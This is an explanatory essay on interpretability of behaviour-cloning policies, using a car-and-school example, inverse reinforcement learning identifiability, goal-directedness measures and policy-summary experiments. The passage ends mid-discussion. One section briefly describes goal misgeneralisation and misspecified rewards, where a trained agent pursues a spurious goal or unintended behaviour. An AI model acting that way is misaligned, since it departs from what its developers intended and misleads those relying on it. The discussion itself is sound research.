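# Why behaviour cloning policies are hard to explain as a whole, and the methods used in place of a reward function

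## What behaviour cloning is and what a global explanation must do

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by copying a demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another program. The demonstrator performs a task while a recorder logs each situation and the demonstrator's action. A neural network then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to output the recorded action when given the recorded situation, so nobody has to specify the task's objective. Behaviour cloning is one of the two main branches of imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn skills from demonstrations. The other, inverse reinforcement learning, first tries to work out the demonstrator's objective and then trains a machine to pursue it.

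The lack of an objective makes cloning easy to apply, but it also makes the trained network harder to understand as a whole. If a system was built to maximise a score, we can at least summarise its behaviour by saying that it tends to do whatever raises the score. We have no such summary for a cloned network, only its weights and the recordings it was trained on.

### One car, two routes and three ways to train

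A car drives through a small town whose streets form a grid. The *state* is the information the car's next move depends on, which here is the junction where it stands. Its *actions* are to drive one block north, south, east or west. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action, written π(a | s). The car starts at junction A and has to reach a depot three blocks east along the main road.

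A *reward function* scores states or actions. In this example, each block driven gives a reward of −1 and arriving at the depot gives 10. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, here a single trip, so the three-block main road gives 10 − 3 = 7. A detour of one block north, three east and one south gives 10 − 5 = 5. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example omits.) The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. If the car takes the shortest way after its first move, the Q-values at A are 7 for east and 5 for north. Comparing these two values can explain why the car turns east.

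Now suppose that a human driver makes the trip ten times. There is a school on the first block of the main road, so on eight schooldays the driver turns north at A, and on two Sundays the driver goes straight along the main road. The recorder logs junctions and turns but not dates. Behaviour cloning adjusts the parameters θ of a policy so as to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

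$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum runs over the N recorded pairs of state and action. For junction A, it is 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of turning north. This is greatest at p = 0.8, so the best possible clone turns north four times in five, regardless of the day of the week. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared error between the network's action and the demonstrator's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several common losses.

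Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, differs from this by less than one might expect. In its simplest policy-gradient form, the textbook derivation by Gammelli and colleagues arrives at this direction for changing the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)\, R(\tau^i)$$

V is the expected return, N is now the number of trial episodes, R(τⁱ) is the return of episode i, and the policy chooses the actions. If a demonstrator chooses the actions instead and the factor R(τⁱ) is removed, the expression becomes the gradient of the cloning objective, up to a constant. The consequences of an action enter the training only through that factor. A car that learned from the rewards above would try both routes, collect 7 on one and 5 on the other, and gradually come to favour the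 main road. The clone is given the demonstrator's turns but no information about the return from either route. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, also produce estimated Q-values that an explainer can inspect, but plain cloning does not.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. In the town, a penalty of more than 2 for passing the school on a schoolday would fit all ten trips, because the main road would then be worth less than 5 on schooldays and still 7 on Sundays. Any penalty above 2 fits them equally well, and in general many reward functions can lead to the same policy. The inference also needs the date among the recorded states, and an analyst without it is no better placed than the clone. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025)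 distinguishes cloning, which learns *how* the expert solves a task, from inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer *why* the expert behaves that way.

Gammelli and colleagues describe hybrids of copying and reward, which keep the supervised procedure but add reward information by discarding demonstrations with low returns, giving the policy a target return as an extra input, or multiplying each term of the cloning loss by the action's *advantage*, its Q-value minus the average value of the state. For the clone at junction A, that average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. East has an advantage of 1.6 and north has −0.4, so the weighted loss would push the car east, towards the main road and past the school, against the habit of the driver it was supposed to copy. A clone trained without any reward information is harder to explain than these hybrids.

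### Why the question is current

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the first successes of behaviour cloning. ALVINN was a network built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 that steered a vehicle from camera images. It had a 30 by 32 grid of input units, five hidden units and 30 outputs, for a total of just under 5,000 connection weights.

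Its present-day relatives are far larger. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs motor actions. Engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviewed 89 works on these and related systems and found that most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Much of the robot data consists of demonstrations. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot episodes, and π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from people operating robots remotely. Teams adapting a model to their own robot use supervised fine-tuning by default.

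Many robot policies in 2026 are trained largely by imitation, but some also use reinforcement learning. Kadam and Parsa report that reinforcement learning from deployed robots has recently become practical at scale. One method, RECAP, combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and trains the policy to take account of how much better than expected each action turned out. Developers have applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

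### Local and global explanations

Researchers have built most tools for explaining policies around agents that learned from rewards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers on such agents and repeats a distinction from an earlier survey by Puiutta and Veith. A *local explanation* accounts for one action, while a *global explanation* describes the policy as a whole. "The car turned north at A this morning because the camera picked up a school sign" is local. "The car takes the shortest route that avoids the school" is global, because it implies something about how the car behaves at every junction in town.

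Saulières sorts the methods according to whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Methods for explaining a whole policy include using one simple enough to read, such as a decision tree or a short program, which can be trained directly or fitted afterwards to imitate an opaque network. Other methods summarise the policy through selected episodes or critical states, reformulate the environment in a readable form, or provide tools for visual analysis. Several of these can be applied to clones without much trouble. For example, fitting a readable imitation requires only the network's inputs and outputs. Methods that depend on Q-values or a known reward can't be used for clones.

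In the literature, whether an explanation is global or local does not depend on whether it uses reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) treats reward decomposition, which splits the expected return of an action into its components, as a local method. Suppose passing the school on a school day carries a penalty of 4. The expected return of taking the main road is then 10 for arrival, minus 3 for distance and 4 for the school, which leaves 3, while the detour's is 5. This explains one turn at one junction well. Explaining the whole policy also requires showing that the same components account for the car's behaviour everywhere else.

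The step is hard mainly because of the number of states. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, a 2022 user study discussed below, lists this and the complexity of the agents' computations as obstacles. A policy for a town with a hundred junctions fits on one page. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per channel, can take more than 10 to the power of 360,000 values, and a robot policy has an output for each.

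### Four tests

Four tests follow from what a global explanation is for. They are a working yardstick and not a standard that the field has adopted.

A global explanation should let its reader predict the policy's actions in states that were not used to make the explanation. The entry "at A, north with probability 0.8" is exactly right about junction A but doesn't help the reader predict the driver's choice one block further on. The description "shortest route that avoids the school" gives a prediction even at junctions the driver never visited, and an observer can check it. This matters especially for clones, because their small errors can carry them into states that the demonstrations hardly cover. Collections of example episodes can fail this test. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's reading of a policy depended heavily on which examples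 they saw.

A global explanation should also be as short as possible for a given level of predictive accuracy. Being shorter than the policy is not enough, because any sentence is shorter than 7 billion parameters. Brevity and accuracy conflict, and Admoni and colleagues note that simplified models of a policy, such as decision trees, trade accuracy for readability. Readers also don't seem to want brevity for its own sake. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations with contrastive ones, which describe a policy partly by where it matches another policy. Participants generally preferred the complete version, on at least one measure, when it was no longer than the contrastive one. When the contrastive version was much shorter, the study found no significant difference.

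Whether a reward function is the shortest good description depends on the task, as two examples from Osa and colleagues show. For a four-legged robot that must choose footholds, a reward for stable footholds is compact and also works on new terrain, unlike a record of past footholds. For many manipulation tasks, it is hard to find the features needed to build a reward, and the distribution of demonstrated movements may be the shorter description.

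Third, the explanation must still hold when the environment changes. If the street one block north of A is closed, the rule "north at A, then east" describes a trip that no car can make, while "shortest open route that avoids the school" still gives a route. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city. The robot can't use a copied right turn at an intersection the expert never visited, but it can still apply a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

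However, the explanation has to match what the policy does after the change, and a clone may fail. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and Kadam and Parsa point to evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. If the clone drives up to the barrier and stops there, an explanation that predicted the stop would pass this test, but "shortest open route" would not, because it describes sensible driving rather than what the clone does.

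The last test is whether the explanation describes the clone and not merely the demonstrator. "It avoids the school when children are about" is true of the driver but not of the clone, which has no access to the date. The clone takes the detour on four Sundays in five and drives past the school on one schoolday in five. Osa and colleagues describe the same problem in robotics: if a person steers around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not register, the robot learns to make the detour even when the obstacle is gone. Explanations in fluent prose carry a related risk. Admoni and colleagues, who used a language model to summarise agents from logs of their behaviour, caution that such models can produce plausible text that does not match what the agent does.

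None of these tests is hard to pass on its own. The network's weights, for example, pass every test except brevity, and a slogan is brief but may fail all the others.

### The claim

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that asking why an expert acts, and so recovering a reward function, offers deeper interpretability than copying the expert and generalises better when the task or the environment's dynamics change. The corresponding claim about clones is that explaining a policy by a reward does better on the four tests than the alternatives. These include scores for how much each input contributed to an action, simpler models or rules fitted to the policy, links from its behaviour to particular demonstrations, and experiments on the network's internal activations.

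The town example makes the claim plausible. A single penalty for passing the school covers every junction, can be stated in one line and still applies when a road closes. But the evidence for that penalty came from the driver's ten trips, and the clone breaks the rule on one schoolday in five. So far nothing has established that reward-based explanations keep their advantage when they have to explain the clone rather than the driver.

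## Theory: what a reward function explains and why a cloned policy does not reveal one

A reward function does not name a single action. To get a policy from it, we also need the environment's *dynamics*, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a *planner*, a procedure that finds the actions with the highest return. A planner can work backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the value of an action is just its reward. One step earlier, it is the reward plus the best value available from the next state, and so on back to the start:

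$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In each state the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. A reward can therefore explain a whole policy in the sense that, together with the dynamics and the planner, it determines the action in every state (apart from ties), including states in which nobody has watched the agent.

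### A goal cell and a table of moves

An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 grid with walls between some neighbouring cells, and takes the shortest path to a goal cell. We could describe its policy with a table that lists one move per cell. Picking one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits. We could instead name the goal cell, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A reader can rebuild the table by counting the steps from each cell to the goal and choosing, in each cell, a move that lowers the count.

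The goal is thirty times shorter to describe than the table, and it still applies when the grid changes. If someone moves a wall, the reader can count the steps again and get a new policy from the same 6.6 bits. The table still lists the old moves, some of which now run into the wall, and doesn't show what to do instead.

This comparison favours the goal because it assumes that the reader already has a planner, a rule for breaking ties and a map. The grid has 180 borders between neighbouring cells, so a map of arbitrary walls can take 180 bits. Adding the goal brings the total to about 187 bits, which is hardly less than the table and does not include the planner. The goal saves many bits only if the reader already knows the map or can use it for many policies.

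The comparison also assumes that some goal generates the policy. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, but only 100 goal cells. Richer reward functions can generate more of these tables, but they take more bits to write down. If a policy heads for the goal except in a few cells, each exception takes about 8.2 bits to list, 6.6 for the cell and 1.6 for the choice among the other three moves. With 24 exceptions, the goal and the list of exceptions together take more bits than the table.

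Leaving the planner out of the description length can badly distort comparisons of this kind. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared descriptions of a system by its goal with descriptions by its input-output rule, giving shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. They warned that with one natural choice of prior, almost everything may look like an agent, because planning adds nothing to the length of the goal-based description. To correct for this, they suggested counting the goal's length twice.

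### Where the claim comes from

The argument that a reward function is a short description of a task or behaviour goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the earliest machine learning papers on the subject. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, quotes their stronger version of the claim, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their more careful version, that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

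A goal cell defines the task for any agent in any maze, but whether it also describes what an agent does depends on that agent's policy. An explanation of a clone has to describe behaviour, and Ng and Russell claimed only that a reward function "often" does that.

The claim is a premise, not a theorem, and course slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a "presupposition" of inverse reinforcement learning. It rests mainly on the kind of reasoning that the grid illustrates. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies it even to slight changes, such as a different amount of noise in the environment's transitions. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds experimental support. In it, Fu, Luo and Levine inferred rewards that remained useful after the dynamics changed, and their method greatly outperformed earlier ones in such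 tests. But they used the inferred reward to train a new policy, so their result supports the reward as a portable definition of the task and gives no reason to think that the old policy, unchanged, would have behaved sensibly under the new dynamics.

The main obstacle to inferring a reward function from a cloned policy is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

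### Every policy that mixes its actions is optimal for some reward

The simplest case of degeneracy is a reward of zero everywhere. All policies then earn the same return, so all of them are optimal and the reward predicts nothing. To avoid this, theorists often study *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, in which the agent also collects a bonus at each step for the randomness of its choice. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). With this bonus, each reward function has exactly one optimal policy:

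$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

V is the *soft value* of the state, and Q is now the reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. Better actions get higher probabilities, and every action has a probability above zero.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards lead to a given policy in this setting. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for episodes of T steps. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function ν of time and state whose final value ν_T is zero. Then the reward

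$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

makes that policy optimal, with ν as its soft value.

The proof is by backward induction. At the last step there is no future value, so Q equals the reward, log π + ν. Summing exp Q over the actions gives exp ν, because the probabilities sum to one. The soft value V is therefore ν, and exp(Q − V) is π. One step earlier, the term −γE[ν] in the reward cancels the future value, so Q is again log π + ν. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

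Suppose ν is zero everywhere, and the policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The formula gives left a reward of log 0.9 = −0.105 and right a reward of log 0.1 = −2.303. An agent that maximises these rewards plus the entropy bonus goes left with probability exp(−0.105), which is 0.9. The rewards are just the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, so we have learned nothing new from them.

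Other choices of ν produce rewards that sound more like explanations. Suppose that going left leads to a place L and that there is no discounting. If ν is 5 at L and zero elsewhere, the reward for going left is −5.105, and the agent seems to put up with an unpleasant move to reach a place worth 5. If ν is −5 at L, the reward is 4.895, and the agent seems to enjoy the move enough to tolerate a bad destination. Both rewards lead to the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. Shehab and colleagues give an everyday example, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

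A general reward function takes more numbers to specify than a policy. Cao and colleagues counted the free numbers in each. For the grid, a policy that assigns probabilities to moves has three free numbers per cell, or 300, while a reward for every cell and move has 400. The extra 100 come from the free choice of ν, one number per cell. The goal cell took only 6.6 bits to specify because we had restricted the choice to rewards that single out one cell.

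*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results beyond small tabular problems to general state and action spaces, which matters for robots, whose positions and movements are continuous. The theorem does not cover policies that always take the same action in a given state, because they give every other action zero probability and log 0 is undefined. Inferring a reward from these policies is no easier, since they reveal which action is best but not by how much (*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

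Infinitely many reward functions account for a clone, but none is both short and privileged. A reward is privileged if something besides its fit to the behaviour singles it out, such as its use in training. Shehab and colleagues call it "not particularly meaningful" to recover just any reward that fits, so they looked for the simplest one, either the reward that changes least often over time or the one that needs the fewest features. This is a reasonable way to choose, but the simplest reward that fits may still be long. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, warn that matching an expert's behaviour accurately can make the reward "overly complex and brittle to small changes".

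Watching the agent in a second environment removes most of the ambiguity if the agent plans. Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, provided that the reward is the same in both and the agent acts optimally in each. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on results of this kind to give conditions under which an inferred reward carries over to new dynamics.

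A clone does not replan when the dynamics change. If its inputs do not reflect the change, it chooses the same actions with the same probabilities in both environments. Cao and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their theorem covers it. When the policy is the same in both environments, the only reward consistent with both is log π plus a constant. An experiment that would reveal a planner's goal therefore recovers only the clone's own action probabilities.

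### Measuring how well a goal describes a policy

Since some reward function always fits, it is more useful to ask how much a short one helps us predict behaviour. Most work on this question starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett considers this justified when it helps us predict. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because Newtonian physics predicts the stone's path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "keeps the room at 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule for switching the heating on.

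Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They defined an agent as a system best described by the function it optimises and a device as one best described by its input-output rule, and used Bayes' rule to compare the two. In their grid world, an agent heads for one of four coloured balloons, while a device reacts only to its last move and the type of cell ahead. Suppose an object already moving right takes ten more steps to the right through open cells, straight towards the red balloon, with no other balloon in that direction. Their formulas give these steps a probability of about 1 in 44 if the object is an agent and 1 in 286 if it is a device. Starting from even odds, the probability that the object is an agent is therefore 0.87. Yet a device with the rule "keep going" would fit the ten steps perfectly. The agent hypothesis is more probable because it spreads its probability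 over fewer possibilities, so the result depends heavily on which goals and devices the analyst allowed. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

A later measure gives a degree instead of a verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a proposed utility function U, which plays the part of the reward, and ask how much better it predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. They compare the policy with a family of imperfect optimisers π_β, where β sets how consistently the optimiser chooses better actions. With k actions available at each step, the score is

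$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_t \Big( \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k} \Big) \Big]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between a direction that leads to cheese and one that does not. If the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the optimiser that best predicts its moves gives them an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

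The same arithmetic applies to the car at junction A. The clone takes the detour with probability 0.8, so a preference for the detour scores 0.19. The driver, who knows the date, always follows the rule "avoid the school on schooldays, otherwise take the shortest road", so that rule scores 0.69. The rule is equally short in both cases, but it predicts the driver far better than the clone.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal square, a cliff to avoid and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They replaced a growing share of an optimal policy's actions with random ones, from a tenth to nine-tenths. The score for the environment's own reward fell towards zero, and so did the score when they used a neural network to search for the utility function over states that best predicted the policy. The measure can therefore show that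 no goal over states describes a policy well, which the mere existence of a rationalising reward cannot show.

The measure avoids the log-policy reward only because the analyst excludes the policy's own actions from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. But a policy that pursues something nobody thought to include may get a misleadingly low score. The calculation may also be infeasible when states have many dimensions, as camera images do.

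Two groups doubt that any such measure can separate systems with goals from systems without them. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every system in their framework has at least one description, possibly trivial, on which it acts optimally given some goal and some beliefs about its surroundings. The beliefs add a great deal of freedom, since even a car that drives into a barrier is perfectly rational if we assume it believes the road is open. They also showed that such a description can pick out a single system only if that system is deterministic. At junction A, for example, an ideal agent without an entropy bonus mixes two actions only when both are equally good, and then every other mixture is as good as 0.8 and 0.2. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told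 apart in principle.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. One of its objections is that behaviour does not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger.

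Someone who only wants to explain a policy can accept much of this, because an explanation is meant to give a short model that fits the policy well. The objection about detail is harder to set aside. "Avoid the school", "avoid children" and "avoid streets with a yellow sign" may all fit the same ten trips and still lead to different predictions in the next town. They can be told apart by their predictions in new states, but not by a score computed on the trips. The user experiments discussed below test whether people predict better when they know an inferred goal.

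### What a training reward explains

The reward used in reinforcement learning directly explains only how training selected the policy, although it is often short and seems to give the agent a privileged explanation that a clone lacks. In the policy-gradient formula given earlier, the reward affects updates only through the returns of episodes the agent has tried. Two reward functions that give equal returns on all those episodes therefore produce the same updates and, given the same starting weights and random choices, exactly the same network.

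Suppose a goal marker always stands in the top right corner of the grid during training. "Reach the marker" and "reach the top right corner" then give equal returns in every episode. If someone later puts the marker in the bottom left corner, the network may go to the marker, to the old corner or to neither, and knowing which reward the engineers intended does not tell us which. MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating "true" goals, which predict behaviour well across such changes, from spurious goals, which happen to predict it on one distribution, perhaps because they correlate with the true ones. They cite Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) on this kind of failure, known as goal misgeneralisation. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure covers only the distribution at hand, and they leave the separation to future work.

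Their second CliffWorld experiment shows that the training reward may not be the best description of a policy, even when the policy is optimal and nothing has changed. They enlarged the goal from one square to a region reaching up to four squares along two edges of the grid. As the task became easier, the training reward predicted the optimal policy less and less well, while a utility function found by search still scored highly. This was because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares described it better.

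Misspecified rewards are a different problem. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) notes that a badly specified reward can lead to unexpected behaviour that does not match what people intended. The reward as written may then explain the agent's behaviour very well, even though the engineers' intention does not.

Defenders of reward-based explanation can fairly reply to the marker example that the reward still predicts behaviour where training has succeeded, because few kinds of behaviour earn a high return. Suppose that each move on the grid earns a reward of −1, that the shortest trips take 10 moves on average, and that the trained policy averages 10.5. If every move changes the cell, a detour adds an even number of moves, so at least 2. Since the average excess is only 0.5, a reader who knows the reward, the map and the policy's average can predict,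 without seeing any trips, that at least three in four follow a shortest path.

This reply holds for starting points and layouts like those behind the average. It is weaker where many actions earn the same return, because the reward then does not determine which of them the policy takes. It also does not depend on how the policy was trained. If an analyst writes down a reward for a clone and the clone averages 10.5 moves, the same bound holds. Reinforcement learning supplies a candidate reward in advance and tends to raise the return, whereas for a clone the analyst has to guess a reward and then measure how well the clone does on it. The theoretical gap between clones and agents trained by reinforcement learning is therefore real, but smaller than the phrase "no reward function" suggests.

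### Whether a clone inherits its expert's goal

The most natural candidate for explaining a cloned policy is the expert's goal. If the clone matched the expert's action probabilities in every state, the two policies would be the same function. Every reward that rationalises the expert would then rationalise the clone, and both would get the same score on any measure based on behaviour. A goal that gives a short description of the expert would also give an equally short description of the clone.

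Real clones fall short of this. At junction A, the missing date alone cuts the score from 0.69 to 0.19. Small errors can also change the score a lot. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the first state and so reach different parts of the environment.

A cloned policy is also harder to explain when its demonstrations come from experts with different goals. Shah and colleagues simulated two experts on a grid of 6 by 6 tiles, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, both barred from water. They mixed ten routes from each without labels. Their algorithm sorted the routes into groups, fitted a preference to each group and inferred which tiles were forbidden to both experts. Plain cloning would not sort the twenty routes. Where the grass and rock routes diverge, the best clone would take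 each about half the time, so an accurate explanation would need both preferences and a roughly even random choice between them.

The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither expert happened to visit. Goals inferred from demonstrations are thus least reliable in states the demonstrations leave out, where we most need a prediction.

A changed environment is the hardest case. An expert who sees that a wall has moved plans a new path, but the cloning loss does not require the clone to do the same. If all the demonstrations come from one layout, "go to the goal" and "repeat the recorded moves" fit them equally well. Later experiments suggest that some robot policies do replay recorded positions.

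If the demonstrations cover many layouts and the network receives the layout as an input, repeating one set of moves no longer fits. The network has to choose roughly the moves a planner would, at least on the layouts it has seen. The goal can describe the network well even if the network contains no planner. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A description of its weights would be long and apparently arbitrary, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

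This makes it possible for a clone to inherit a goal, but not necessarily likely in any given case. Even the small grid allows 2¹⁸⁰ wall layouts, about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, so no set of demonstrations can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The clone's behaviour in the other layouts depends on how the network generalises, which the theory of rewards does not address.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a type of experiment that can help, although it was designed for a different kind of system. The experimenter first tests whether the agent can do the task, then alters the environment in controlled ways to see whether it still acts towards the goal. The experimenter also examines the agent's internal activations. For the grid clone, this would mean moving the walls and the goal separately and comparing the clone's moves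 with the planner's. Recordings of the expert cannot replace this test, since they contain none of the clone's own choices. Even recordings of the clone would not be enough for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which requires running various policies in the environment.

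## Experiments on summarising a policy by its goals or by examples of its actions

Anyone who can run a clone can watch what it does, but not in every state. *Policy summarisation* means showing what a policy does in a few chosen states so that a person can predict what it will do in others. The examples are often video clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines a summary as k trajectories, each consisting of l consecutive states and the agent's actions in them.

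People who see examples of an agent's actions may infer a goal and work out how an agent with that goal would act elsewhere, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Or they may expect the agent to act in a new state as it did in a similar one, which is closer to behaviour cloning. Experiments with people can therefore test whether goals help them predict what a policy will do.

### Choosing states by what is at stake

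HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir (2018), looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. It scores each state by the difference between its largest and smallest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At junction A, going east has a Q-value of 7 and going north has 5, so the score is 2. Suppose the road later crosses a railway and a train is coming. If waiting has a Q-value of 4 and driving on has −100, the crossing scores 104, so a clip of the crossing enters the summary long before one of junction A.

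*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original user study, in which people watched highlights of three Pac-Man agents with increasing amounts of training. The highlights helped people judge the agents' relative skill more accurately than clips chosen by other methods did. But ranking agents by skill is easier than predicting their next moves. The highlights also show an agent's best performance, so they are less useful for finding its weaknesses.

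A clone has no Q-values for the formula, and computing them requires a reward. In the small Pac-Man game of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward came from one of two scenarios, EAT or HUNT, so the same position could matter a lot in one and little in the other. We can run a clone to see where its actions lead, but without a reward we can't tell how good the results are. An analyst could choose a reward and estimate Q-values from many runs. The scores would measure what is at stake under the analyst's reward, which could help with a safety inspection but might have little to do with why the clone acts as it does.

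Even genuine Q-values do not always identify informative states. In the EAT scenario, the highest scores went to positions right next to food, where, according to *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Pac-Man would not need guidance.

### Choosing states by how decided the policy is

The usual substitute uses only the action probabilities to measure the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice in each state, and treats low entropy as a sign of importance. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses this measure as one of six criteria for choosing examples. The examples were somewhat more informative when the measure had more weight, but the test used a policy trained on a reward, and a neural network took the place of a human reader.

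The substitute can be justified for an agent that is optimal with the entropy bonus described earlier. Such an agent takes each action with probability exp(Q − V), so the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. A strong preference for one action therefore means that the choice matters. If the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, their Q-values differ by log 99, or about 4.6.

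In a clone, a strong preference means only that the demonstrators acted consistently. Suppose two streets lead to the depot equally fast and the driver always takes the left one out of habit. The driver also always waits for trains at the railway crossing. If the clone copies each choice with probability 0.99, both states have an entropy of 0.056, so the habit looks as important as the crossing when judged by entropy. HIGHLIGHTS would score the habit 0 and the crossing 104.

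A summary that selects low-entropy states can also omit a state that matters. If half the drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and half on the right, the clone's entropy there is about 0.69, so the summary leaves the tree out, even though driving straight on would wreck the car. The original HIGHLIGHTS score would include the tree, but the variant that *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses would not, because it subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best, and left and right are equally good. A clone trained to minimise squared error typically outputs one steering angle with no probabilities, so there is no entropy to measure.

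### A direct test of goals against imitation

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, started from the reader instead of the state. They looked for the k examples T from which a given kind of reader M could best reconstruct the agent's policy π*:

$$\max_T \; \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

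Here π̂ is the reader's reconstruction of the policy and ρ measures its similarity to the real one. The experiments simulated two kinds of reader. The goal-inferring reader finds a weighted sum of state features that would explain the examples as a reward, then plans with it. Summaries for this reader consist of trajectories that rule out as many wrong rewards as possible. The imitating reader assumes that the agent acts similarly in similar states. Summaries for this reader are built by repeatedly adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

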